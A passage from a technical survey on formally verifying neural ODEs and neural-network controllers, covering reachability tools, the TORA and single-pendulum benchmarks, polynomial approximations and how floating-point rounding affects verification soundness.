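A neural ODE is already a dynamical system, so it needs no rewriting. Its hidden state z follows a learned differential equation ż = g(z), where g is a network. A numerical solver integrates this equation over a fixed time, usually 1, and passes the final state to the next layer. To prove that a range of altered images cannot change the label, a verifier needs the set of states reachable at t = 1 from the initial states those images produce. When a neural ODE models a physical system instead, the states before the final time matter too.

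*On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) presented an early method whose bounds hold only with a stated probability. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022), Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues extended NNV to give strict bounds for networks that mix neural ODEs with ordinary layers. Their tool, NNVODE, uses star sets for ordinary layers and linear ODEs, and CORA's zonotopes for nonlinear ODEs.

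The NNVODE evaluation used six handwritten-digit classifiers, with 50 images for each. When every pixel could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, NNVODE proved that the label would stay the same for 96 to 98 percent of the images on the three fully connected models, in about half a second or less per image. On the three convolutional models, it proved this for 86, 100 and 100 percent of the images, but the largest model took 29 minutes per image.

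The ODE layer in each of these classifiers was linear, ż = Az, which amounts to multiplying its input by the fixed matrix e^A. The results are therefore weak evidence about classifiers with nonlinear ODE layers.

The nonlinear models in the same paper were far smaller. On an oscillator model, adding two state variables increased the fastest method's time from 34 to 441 seconds, and three other zonotope-based methods exceeded the two-hour limit. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, JuliaReach took 36 seconds to cover two seconds of motion, while NNVODE took 835 seconds.

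Flow* timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE, although Verisig had used it on networks with hundreds of neurons. Part of the reason is probably that each neuron's equation in Verisig's encoding contains only its own value and a constant input, while in a neural ODE every variable can affect every other. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also tried only three to five settings per tool and say that better ones may exist.

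Adaptive solvers create another difficulty because they adjust their step sizes to the input, so different images in one set can lead to different sequences of steps. In *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues restrict the solver to discrete step sizes so that their tool, GAINS, can represent the possible sequences as a graph.

*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) reduces the computation by bounding the reachable states with boxes. It replaces each variable with two, one for the lower end of its interval and one for the upper end. A single trajectory of this doubled system bounds all trajectories of the original. The boxes are looser than zonotopes but quicker to compute.

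### From a residual network to its continuous counterpart

A residual network adds each block's output to its input, so one block computes y = u + f(u). The same formula is one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to integrate ẋ = f(x), with a step length of 1. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) shows that the two models converge as the steps become shorter. For a single block with a full step, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bound the remaining gap. By Taylor's theorem, the neural ODE's output is

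x(1) = u + f(u) + ½ f′(x*) f(x*),

where f′ is the matrix of partial derivatives and x* is an unknown state along the trajectory. The last term is the gap, and the method bounds it over every state the neural ODE visits between t = 0 and t = 1. With several variables, x* can differ from one coordinate to the next, which the paper overlooks. The computed bound still holds in its experiment because it is a box that covers each coordinate separately.

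Suppose f(x) = −x/2 and the input lies between 1 and 2. The residual network's outputs fill [0.5, 1]. The neural ODE multiplies each input by e^(−1/2), or about 0.607, and its states stay between 0.607 and 2 throughout. The neural ODE's output exceeds the residual network's by x*/8, where x* is one of these states, so the gap lies in [0.076, 0.25]. Adding this interval to the residual network's outputs gives [0.576, 1.25], which contains the neural ODE's true range of [0.607, 1.213]. Since 1.25 is below 1.3, the neural ODE meets a specification with an upper limit of 1.3. To verify the residual network from the neural ODE instead, the method adds the negated gap to the neural ODE's outputs.

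Sayed and colleagues tested this on a five-variable neural ODE with tanh activations. An earlier bound allowed a gap of 0.64 in every coordinate, which was too large to prove the safety property for either model. The new bound was at most 0.064 in any coordinate, and its box had about one 16-millionth of the volume. This was tight enough to transfer the proof from either model to the other.

The computational saving is less clear. Both versions of the method begin by enclosing every state of the neural ODE from t = 0 to t = 1, and the last part of that enclosure already bounds the neural ODE's output. Using the residual network to verify the neural ODE therefore saves time only if a rough enclosure is enough to bound the gap. The method also covers only a single block with smooth activations. Extending it to several blocks would require f to change with t, because blocks usually have different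 weights.

### A network in place of the plant

In 2018 Ivanov and colleagues also considered replacing the plant with a ReLU network, but they saw no clear way to relate a proof about the network to the real plant. In *Neural Abstractions* (2023), Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe solved this by certifying a bound on the network's error. They train a network to approximate the plant's equations, then search for states where the error exceeds the bound. They add any such states to the training data and repeat the process until a solver proves that none remain.

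Adding the error bound as a disturbance produces a neural ODE that includes every behaviour of the plant. Wherever the same ReLUs are active, its equations are linear apart from a constant and the disturbance. SpaceEx can analyse the resulting hybrid system, which has one mode for each pattern of active ReLUs. If the analysis proves this system safe, the original nonlinear plant is safe too.

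## The TORA benchmark: joining a network analysis to a plant analysis

Unlike Verisig, most closed-loop tools use separate methods for the network and the plant and pass sets between them. This works better when the sets preserve the link between the state and the control input. Researchers have tested several ways to preserve this link on TORA (translational oscillations by a rotational actuator), a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring.

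### A cart, a spring and a rotating weight

The spring connects the cart to a wall, and the cart slides without friction. An arm inside the cart carries the weight, and the controller sets the arm's angular acceleration u. Sasaki and colleagues give the equations as

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u,

where x₁ is the cart's position, x₂ its velocity, x₃ the arm's angle and x₄ the arm's angular velocity.

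The arm affects the cart only through the term 0.1 sin(x₃). Without it, the cart would oscillate forever at a constant amplitude of √(x₁² + x₂²). The term can change that amplitude by at most 0.1 per second, so a controller needs at least nine seconds to stop a cart that starts with an amplitude of 0.9.

The benchmark has three controllers and two specifications:

- **Stay in a box.** A ReLU network f with three hidden layers sets u = f(x) − 10 once per second. The starting set is x₁ from 0.6 to 0.7, x₂ from −0.7 to −0.6, x₃ from −0.4 to −0.3 and x₄ from 0.5 to 0.6. All four variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.
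- **Reach a goal.** Two smaller networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, set u = 11f(x) every half second. The starting set is x₁ from −0.77 to −0.75, x₂ from −0.45 to −0.43, x₃ from 0.51 to 0.54 and x₄ from −0.30 to −0.28. Within five seconds, x₁ must lie between −0.1 and 0.2 while x₂ lies between −0.9 and −0.6.

The competition labels the smaller controllers "sigmoid" and "tanh" but describes their activations inconsistently. In one passage, both networks have sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but in the results, one of them has a mixture of ReLU and tanh.

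The second specification requires only a small correction from the controller. From the centre of the starting set, the spring alone would bring the cart to x₁ = 0.21 and x₂ = −0.85 after five seconds, just outside the goal.

### Why two exact tools can give a useless answer

The simplest way to analyse such a loop is to chain two existing tools. At each control step, a network verifier computes the range of u over the current set of states. A reachability tool then computes the states the plant can reach during one control period, allowing any u in that range. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that this approach is easy to prove correct and can use well-engineered tools, but discards the relationship between the control input and the state.

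Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u and the controller is u = −0.5x. The closed loop is x′ = 0.5x, so the true set halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the network verifier correctly computes that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The plant tool then has to include every combination of x and u, even x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the controller outputs u = −0.5 when x = 1. The resulting range for x′ is [−1.5, 1.5].

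The next step starts from this wider range, and the width grows by a factor of 1.5 again. After ten steps, the computed half-width is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, while the true half-width is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

Each tool's result was exact for its own problem, so a more precise network verifier would not reduce the error. The error is dependency loss at the interface between the tools. It can occur without any wrapping, because an interval represents a connected set of real numbers exactly.

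Splitting the starting set can remedy this, but it requires a lot of computation. Each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so keeping the ten-step result inside the original interval takes 58 pieces. If four state variables all behaved this way, it would take 58⁴ pieces, or about 11 million.

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested chaining on TORA with a ReLU controller of 300 neurons. They combined Flow*, the Taylor-model tool that Verisig uses, with Sherlock, which computes a network's output range. Although the starting set was only 0.01 wide in each variable, the enclosure became too large to continue after two control steps. The same combination failed on all ten systems in their main comparison. They attribute the failures to the wrapping effect, but their remedy restores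 the dependency between u and x.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, also warn that simple combinations of tools lead to severe overestimation. They cite Dutta and colleagues' experiments, so their warning isn't independent evidence.

The alternative is to pass on a function instead of a range. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that the starting state determines both the current state and the control input. If an analysis expresses both in terms of the starting state, it can cancel the parts they share. In the example, it would add x and −0.5x to get 0.5x.

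### Replacing the network with a local polynomial

Dutta and colleagues extended Sherlock to produce such a function. At each control step, they replace the network with a polynomial that is accurate only over the current set of states:

1. Sample states from the set, run the network on each one and fit a quadratic polynomial p to the outputs. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the polynomial simple.
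2. Cover the set with boxes and approximate p by a linear function on each box, to within a chosen tolerance.
3. Find the largest and smallest differences between the network and these linear pieces.
4. Add the tolerance to those differences. The result is an interval I such that u lies in p(x) + I for every state in the set.
5. Pass this Taylor model to Flow*, which follows the plant until the next control step.

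Step 2 is needed because comparing a ReLU network directly with a quadratic is a very hard optimisation problem. Once both functions are piecewise linear, step 3 becomes a mixed-integer linear program. A local search along the network's gradients speeds up the solver.

For the first control step of TORA, from the competition's starting set, Dutta and colleagues obtained

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

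with an error of at most 0.018. The fitted polynomial also has quadratic terms, but their coefficients are all below 0.001, so the network is almost linear over this set.

An interval for u would discard its dependence on the state. Over the starting set, u varies by about 0.22 on either side of its central value, and the polynomial accounts for all but 0.018 of that. After one second, the arm's angular velocity is x₄ + u. Adding the separate ranges of x₄ and u gives a half-width of 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27. With the polynomial, the x₄ terms combine into −1.1x₄, and the half-width is at most 0.19. The excess from using separate ranges would carry over into the next control step.

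Dutta and colleagues used this method to enclose all 20 control steps from the full starting set in 36.7 seconds on a laptop. Computing the error between the network and the polynomial took about 80 percent of that time. They warn that larger starting sets need higher-degree polynomials or produce larger errors. The method also works poorly when trajectories spread apart before they converge.

### The error needs a name too

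A polynomial solves only part of the problem, because its error interval can also suffer dependency loss. Suppose the fitted controller in the small example is u = −0.5x ± 0.001. After one step, x is a polynomial plus an error interval. In the next step, ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic adds the error in x to the error it contributes through u, which is half as large, although the two should partly cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1.5 and adds 0.001, so the error interval reaches ±0.113 after ten steps.

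A zonotope can avoid this by giving each new error its own factor β, between −1 and 1. If x contains the term 0.001β, u contains −0.0005β and their sum is 0.0005β, so old errors shrink along with the true set.

| How the analysis represents u | Half-width of x after ten steps |
|---|---|
| Exact function, −0.5x | 0.001 |
| Interval | 58 |
| −0.5x plus an error interval of ±0.001 | 0.114 |
| −0.5x plus 0.001 times a new factor at each step | 0.003 |

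Dutta and colleagues used a Flow* option with a similar purpose. It keeps up to 200 past error intervals in symbolic form instead of merging them immediately.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) bases its analysis on this idea. A symbolic zonotope gives every factor a permanent label. For x = α and u = −0.5α, an ordinary Minkowski sum treats the two sets as unrelated and lists the generators 1 and −0.5 separately, so the sum has a half-width of 1.5. A symbolic zonotope adds the two generators because both carry the label α, which gives a half-width of 0.5. Polynotopes extend the labels to polynomial terms.

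### Bernstein polynomials and POLAR

Chao Huang and colleagues took another route to a local polynomial in ReachNN (2019). They used Bernstein polynomials, which need no fitting. For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = the sum over k from 0 to d of f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. It is a weighted average of the function's values at d + 1 evenly spaced points, with more weight on the points near x.

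The error bound requires only a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the network's output can change, so the method works for any common activation function, including a mixture of several. In one dimension, the error is at most L/(2√d). The tool gets a tighter bound by measuring the error on a grid and using Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps between grid points.

For ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is (x + 1)²/4. It exceeds the ReLU by 0 to 0.25, so lowering it by 0.125 leaves an error of ±0.125. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, which gives an error of ±0.25 on the same range.

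The drawback is the number of samples. A degree-2 polynomial needs samples at three points along each input, or 3⁴ = 81 for TORA. A controller with 12 inputs would need 531,441, and higher degrees need more. This is probably one reason ReachNN*, a later version, was slow on TORA.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this growth by approximating one neuron at a time, because a neuron's activation has only one input, however many state variables there are. Like the later versions of Verisig, it carries Taylor models of the state variables through each layer and replaces a smooth activation with a Taylor polynomial over the range of the neuron's input. For an undecided ReLU, it uses a Bernstein polynomial instead. It then substitutes the Taylor model of the neuron's input into the chosen polynomial, moves high-degree terms into the error interval and adds the approximation error.

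At the last layer, u is a Taylor model in the same variables as the state, so the plant analysis can use it directly. POLAR also limits the growth of the error intervals between layers. If a box of errors with half-widths r passes through weight matrices W₁ and W₂, enclosing the result in a new box after each matrix gives half-widths |W₂||W₁|r. POLAR multiplies the matrices first, which gives |W₂W₁|r. This avoids the kind of wrapping that made the boxes around the turning square grow.

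### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach analyzes the network and the plant with separate methods, and improves how results pass between them. Its algorithm, which Christian Schilling and colleagues describe in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems*, uses Taylor models to represent the plant's states as they change and zonotopes to represent the values inside the network.

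At the end of a control period, the Taylor model expresses each state variable as a polynomial in shared factors α₁, …, αₙ, plus an error interval. The linear terms become zonotope generators, one per factor. A box encloses the nonlinear terms and the error interval, and adds one generator per state variable.

DeepZ then passes this zonotope through the network. It rescales and combines generators and adds new ones, but each original factor, such as α₁, keeps its own generator from input to output. The algorithm can therefore convert the result back into a linear function of the original factors, plus an interval for everything the network analysis added. The plant tool receives x and u as functions of the same factors.

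In the small example, x = α becomes a zonotope with the generator 1, and the network maps this generator to −0.5. Converting back gives u = −0.5α, so x + u = 0.5α. Because the method acts only at the interface, either analysis can be improved without redesigning the other. However, each conversion preserves only linear dependencies, so if u depends on α², that part of the relationship ends up in an interval.

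### Polynomial zonotopes for the whole loop

CORA can keep higher-order dependencies because it uses polynomial zonotopes for both parts. Xie and Alanwar define a polynomial zonotope as the set of all points

c + m₁g₁ + … + mₕgₕ + β₁k₁ + … + β_q k_q.

Each mᵢ is a product of powers of shared factors, such as α₁ or α₁²α₂, and every α and β lies between −1 and 1. The vectors gᵢ represent the dependencies between variables, while the vectors kⱼ form an ordinary zonotope for independent errors. For example, the points (α, α²) trace a curved arc, which an ordinary zonotope could only enclose in a shape with straight sides.

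A polynomial map sends a polynomial zonotope to another polynomial zonotope without error, because substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial. A network's activation functions are not polynomials, so they must be approximated. In 2023, Niklas Kochdumper and colleagues described a method for approximating them in open and closed loops. The method bounds each neuron's input, replaces the activation function with a low-degree polynomial over that range, and adds an independent generator for the approximation error.

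The state and the network's output then share the same factors, and CORA passes them together to its plant analysis. No conversion is needed because that analysis can also use polynomial zonotopes.

The drawback is that the number of terms grows. Squaring a polynomial with 20 terms can produce 210, and the next layer squares the result. The tool has to merge small terms into independent generators, which discards some dependencies. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA can also automatically refine the approximations of individual neurons when the enclosure is too loose.

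### TORA in the 2026 competition

CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach verified all three controllers at ARCH-COMP 2026. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. The three tools ran on the same type of server. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, so the next table leaves it out.

| Tool | ReLU controller, stay in the box | Subsets of the starting set | Sigmoid controller, reach the goal | Tanh controller, reach the goal |
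|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.0 s | none reported | 4.7 s | 2.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 12 | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |
| JuliaReach | 65.6 s | 240 | 0.15 s | 0.12 s |

The subsets apply only to the ReLU controller. CROWN-Reach divided the range of x₁ into four parts and that of x₂ into three. JuliaReach split all four variables, into 4, 4, 3 and 5 parts, because the approximation error would otherwise grow too large.

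The number of subsets is probably a better guide to precision than the run times. JuliaReach analysed its 240 boxes one after another, at about 0.27 seconds each, although it could have analysed them in parallel. It took 232 seconds in 2025, and the improvement since then came mainly from rewritten Taylor-model software, not from a new algorithm.

CORA apparently handled the whole starting set at once, as Dutta and colleagues had in 2019. Both methods allow u to depend on the state through quadratic or higher terms, while JuliaReach's interface keeps only linear ones. This difference may explain why JuliaReach needs so many subsets, but the polynomial fitted for the first control step was almost linear. DeepZ's loose ReLU enclosures may also be a cause, and the competition did not test the two explanations separately.

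The ranking reverses for the smaller controllers, on which JuliaReach was at least 20 times as fast as either of the others. Those problems are much easier because the starting set has about 1/400 of the volume, the horizon is 10 control steps instead of 20, and the networks are smaller. So the results don't show that ReLU controllers are harder to verify than smooth ones.

### Where Taylor expansions stop working

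For smooth activations, most of these tools use Taylor polynomials at some point in their analysis. As described for Verisig, the Taylor series of a sigmoid fails when the input range is too wide. Xie and Alanwar show that the same kind of limit applies to other functions that become infinite at complex numbers near the real line.

The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, and its Taylor series around 0 is 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + … At x = 2, the terms have sizes 1, 4, 16 and 64, so adding more of them makes the approximation worse. This happens because the function becomes infinite at x = i, where the denominator is 1 + i² = 0. Such a point is called a pole, and a Taylor series converges only up to the distance from its center to the nearest pole, which is 1 here.

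If the set extends a distance w on either side of its midpoint and the nearest pole is at distance d, the Taylor error behaves roughly like (w/d)ᴺ for a polynomial of degree N. Raising the degree therefore reduces the error when w is less than d and increases it when w is greater.

A Chebyshev polynomial fits the function at points across the whole range, with more of them near the ends. If the pole lies directly above the midpoint in the complex plane, its error shrinks roughly like ρ⁻ᴺ, where

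ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This number is greater than 1 for every width. It is 2.41 when w = d and 1.62 when w = 2d. A wider set requires a higher degree, but a high enough degree works for any width.

For the sigmoid, whose Taylor limit around 0 is π, a range from −4 to 4 is already too wide. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest error of three kinds of polynomial on that range:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
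|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so the Taylor error at degree 8 is already more than twice the function's full range. Bernstein polynomials do not diverge, but doubling their degree only roughly halves the error.

The Taylor limit is tighter for a sharp gate, a sigmoid σ(x/τ) with a small τ, which engineers use to switch smoothly between control modes. Its nearest poles are at ±πτi, so making the gate ten times sharper makes the limit at the switching point ten times smaller. The limit is lowest when the set is centred on that point.

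### Which verdicts changed

Xie and Alanwar tested the two kinds of polynomial in closed loops, using polynomial zonotopes and degree 4 for both. The verdict depended on the kind of polynomial for two systems, both oscillators without a trained network. One has the damping term x₂/(1 + x₁²), and the other has damping that increases through a sigmoid gate with τ = 0.25. The specification required both variables to stay between −3.2 and 3.2 for 100 steps and to end between −0.5 and 0.5.

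Both methods proved the specification from a moderate starting set. From a set about 1.8 times as wide, only the Chebyshev method proved it. The Taylor enclosure diverged at step 17 on the first system and step 21 on the second, so the Taylor method returned "unknown". In 50,000 simulations of each system, no trajectory broke the specification.

The Taylor and Chebyshev methods gave the same verdicts on TORA. With the sigmoid and tanh controllers, both proved the published specification, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. They differed only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the starting set. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor method could complete the ten control steps from a set up to 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev method from a set up to 102 times as wide. With the tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times. Raising the Taylor degree from 4 to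 8 did not increase the Taylor method's limit with either controller.

Even this advantage disappears if the state must stay within ±2, as in TORA's first specification, because the true trajectories reach the boundary before either enclosure fails. The Chebyshev method proved safety from larger starting sets only when the allowed box was at least twice as wide.

The gains in closed loops are small compared with those on a single function, partly because both methods put a box around some of the error at every step, so wrapping limits them equally. The gains also depend on the strength of the Taylor baseline. On the systems without trained networks, the Chebyshev method's advantage in starting width was 33 to 38 percent in the first experiments, but fell to between 9 and 22 percent after Xie and Alanwar improved the Taylor error bounds.

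Splitting the starting set can also make a failed proof succeed. On the first oscillator, the Taylor method succeeded on a set slightly wider than the one that changed the verdict after cutting it in half, which doubled the running time. For even wider sets, the Chebyshev method also had to split, but into fewer pieces than the Taylor method.

All these proofs apply to a discrete-time version of the plant, which advances the state by a standard numerical formula. Extending them to continuous motion would require bounding the formula's error and enclosing the states between steps. JuliaReach's plant analysis covers continuous motion, so its results on the same systems are stronger.

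## The single pendulum: how the model of time and arithmetic changes the verdict

A proof about a discrete-time plant can contradict a proof about the continuous motion it approximates. In ARCH-COMP's single pendulum, for example, the same network meets its specification under one model of time and violates it under two others. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also reverse a verdict, though usually only when the property holds by a tiny margin.

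### Half a second to get below one radian

A ball sits at the end of a weightless rod, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque T. The angle θ is zero when the rod points straight up. With the benchmark's parameters, the equation of motion that Sasaki and colleagues give becomes

θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

Gravity pulls the rod away from upright, so the torque has to bring it back. Every 0.05 seconds, a network with two hidden layers of 25 ReLUs computes the torque T from the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) and ω between 0 and 0.2 radians per second, so it may already be falling. From 0.5 seconds to 1 second, θ must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

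In 2026 three tools proved that the controller meets this specification: CROWN-Reach in 0.6 seconds, and CORA and JuliaReach in 4.1 seconds each. JuliaReach split the starting set into 12 boxes and used an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹, far smaller than on most of its other benchmarks, which suggests that the margin is small.

The fourth tool, immrax, reported a violation after 0.03 seconds. In a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set (θ = 1.175, ω = 0.2), the pendulum was still above 1 radian after half a second. The tools had also disagreed on this benchmark a year earlier, when immrax first took part. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) attributed that disagreement to immrax's different model of the problem.

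While testing CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the plant with a discrete-time version, sampled trajectories from the starting set and found another violation of the specification.

### Three models of one loop

| Model | Torque | Motion between readings | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | held for 0.05 s | follows the differential equation | holds |
| Continuous feedback | changes at every instant | follows the differential equation | fails |
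| Euler steps | held for 0.05 s | one straight-line step | fails |

A one-variable example shows how the three can differ. The plant is ẋ = x + u, the controller is u = −2x, and x starts at 1. Under continuous feedback, ẋ = −x, so x = e⁻ʰ after time h. A sampled controller holds u at −2 throughout the period, which gives x = 2 − eʰ. An Euler step adds h times the initial rate of change to x, which gives x = 1 − h. The next table shows x after half a second.

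| Control period | Continuous feedback | Sampled | Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.607 | 0.351 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 s | 0.607 | 0.591 | 0.599 |

The sampled controller brings x down fastest because it keeps pushing at full strength while x shrinks. If the specification requires x to be at most 0.4 after half a second, only the sampled loop with the longer period meets it. Shortening the period to 0.05 seconds brings the three values of x within 0.016 of each other, but they would still not all fall on the same side of a 0.595 limit.

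Something similar probably happens with the pendulum. Under continuous feedback, the network can reduce its torque as soon as the rod begins to swing back, while a sampled controller holds its torque until the next reading. Continuous feedback is the limit of ever-shorter control periods, so if immrax's simulation is accurate, a sampled controller that ran fast enough would also violate the specification. A system that tools had verified could therefore violate its specification after being fitted with a faster processor.

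Euler steps introduce a different error. With a step of h = 0.05 seconds, the angle and velocity change by

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + hωₖ and ωₖ₊₁ = ωₖ + h(2 sin θₖ + 8Tₖ).

The new angle depends only on the old velocity, so the step leaves out any acceleration during those 0.05 seconds. If the acceleration a is constant, the missing term is ½h²a.

Suppose the pendulum starts at the upper corner and the torque produces a constant acceleration of −2.2 radians per second squared. After half a second, the true angle is

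1.175 + 0.2 × 0.5 − ½ × 2.2 × 0.5² = 1,

which just meets the requirement. Each Euler step leaves the angle 0.00275 too high, and ten steps leave it at 1.0275. The discrete pendulum gets below 1 one step late, at 0.55 seconds, and violates the specification. The real network's torque varies, so its errors will differ, but an error of this size is enough to reverse a close verdict.

None of the verdicts is a mistake, because each concerns a different system. The sampled model is the closest match for a digital controller that reads its sensors at fixed intervals, and the three proofs apply to that case. The Euler version used by Akinwande and colleagues follows the competition's rules, which define discrete-time versions of the benchmarks by this formula. The pendulum's specification includes a version for steps 10 to 20. CORA can analyse both versions, so a single tool can correctly reach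 opposite verdicts on "the single pendulum".

### One trajectory that bounds all the others

immrax needs continuous feedback because it treats the whole closed loop as one differential equation, ẋ = f(x). As in the mixed-monotonicity method for neural ODEs, its basic version doubles the number of variables to follow the lower and upper ends of a box around the states.

A trajectory can leave the box only by crossing a side. The box therefore contains every trajectory if no state on a side can overtake that side as it moves. For variable i, with lower end lᵢ and upper end uᵢ, the rule is

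- u̇ᵢ is at least the largest value of fᵢ(x) over the states in the box with xᵢ = uᵢ.
- l̇ᵢ is at most the smallest value of fᵢ(x) over the states in the box with xᵢ = lᵢ.

These rules define the doubled system, called the embedding system.

Finding the largest and smallest values of f could require a search at every instant. Mixed monotonicity avoids this by separating how f increases with each variable from how it decreases, so that the bounds can be computed from the endpoints of the intervals. For example, 2 sin θ increases with θ until the rod is horizontal, so at the start gravity's contribution to the acceleration lies between 2 sin(1) = 1.68 and 2 sin(1.175) = 1.85. The torque has no such simple pattern, so immrax bounds it with CROWN, the linear bound propagation method used for image classifiers.

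In the one-variable example, x lies between −1 and 1, so the upper side of the box is at x = 1. The control there is exactly −2, so the side moves inward at a speed of 1. The box shrinks as fast as the true set, with no dependency loss. With more variables, each side fixes only one of them, and the box can become loose.

Rotation is especially bad for this method. The system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ turns the plane once every 2π seconds. If the starting set is a square with half-width 1, the half-width of the box grows as eᵗ and reaches 535 after one full turn, because the embedding system in effect draws a new box at every instant. The turning square in the first example grew only 16-fold because it was boxed eight times per turn.

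For the pendulum, immrax used a newer method that replaces the box with a polytope. The method linearises the motion around a central trajectory and uses this linearisation to move the polytope's sides, so they can turn with the reachable set.

Both methods need only one trajectory, which helps explain immrax's speed. But the guarantee applies to the exact solution of the embedding system. A computer solves that system approximately, so a strict proof also has to account for the solver's error and for rounding.

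### When a verifier ignores rounding

A floating-point operation with a result near 1 has a rounding error of at most about 10⁻¹⁶ with 64-bit numbers and 6 × 10⁻⁸ with 32-bit numbers. The Euler error of 0.00275 per step is about 46,000 times the 32-bit rounding error, so the model of time is likely to matter far more than the arithmetic for the pendulum.

Interval arithmetic can keep bounds valid despite rounding. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so with three decimal places, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. JuliaReach's plant analysis uses interval arithmetic together with Taylor models. Some network verifiers also round outward, but in 2020 most did not account for rounding.

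In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error could produce false proofs. They tested MIPVerify, which turns a ReLU classifier into a mixed-integer program for the optimiser Gurobi. MIPVerify is complete in exact arithmetic, but Gurobi computes in floating point.

Let m be the correct label's smallest margin across all allowed changes to an image. If the label is robust, m is positive. As one image changes gradually into another, m changes continuously, so between a robust image and one with a different label there are images for which m is positive but arbitrarily small. If m is smaller than the rounding error, a correct proof about the exact network does not establish what the network will do when computed with rounding.

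Jia and Rinard found such images by adjusting the brightness of ordinary ones until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then searched the allowed variations of each image for one that the running network labelled differently. Without changing the networks, they found counterexamples for five ways of computing the convolutions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on CPUs and GPUs.

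Jia and Rinard deliberately used images close to the boundary, so the experiment does not show that false proofs are common. They could cause errors more easily when they could also alter the network, and they then caused errors in CROWN as well. This matters if someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

### When the deployed network rounds differently

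Rounding outward ensures that a verifier's bounds contain the exact result, but they may still miss the result that the deployed network computes. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 evaluates to 1 from left to right. If the computer calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. A verifier that uses the first order gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a program using the second order returns.

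The result also depends on the number of digits the computer keeps. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. A layer of a network adds many products, and the order of the additions can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from run to run.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. The paper proves that interval arithmetic and the methods behind CROWN and DeepZ can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

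They also altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its arithmetic. In one test, the altered network was 98.11 percent accurate in one precision and 0.11 percent in the other. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed at least some of the hidden behaviour. Like the altered networks in the 2020 study, these results show what an attacker could do, not how often ordinary networks fail.

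A verifier's bounds can hold for a deployed network if the network always runs its arithmetic in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues suspect that covering every possible order is computationally hard in general. Another option is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which makes the rounding error easier to bound.

A closed-loop analysis can also treat a known bound on the network's rounding error as a bound on a disturbance to the control input. The tool then has to prove safety for every disturbance within that bound. This would work for small errors, but not for a network whose output changes completely when the same numbers are added in a different order.

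### Which counterexamples count

VNN-COMP has to judge counterexamples even though every run of a network involves rounding. Earlier editions accepted small violations of a specification's constraints, including constraints on the input. Ladner and colleagues explain that with this tolerance, two contradictory answers could both be correct.

Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the output must not exceed 1. The property holds, but if the judge accepts inputs up to 1.0001, a tool can submit 1.0001, whose output is also 1.0001, as a counterexample. One tool would then earn points for proving the property and another for submitting a counterexample to it.

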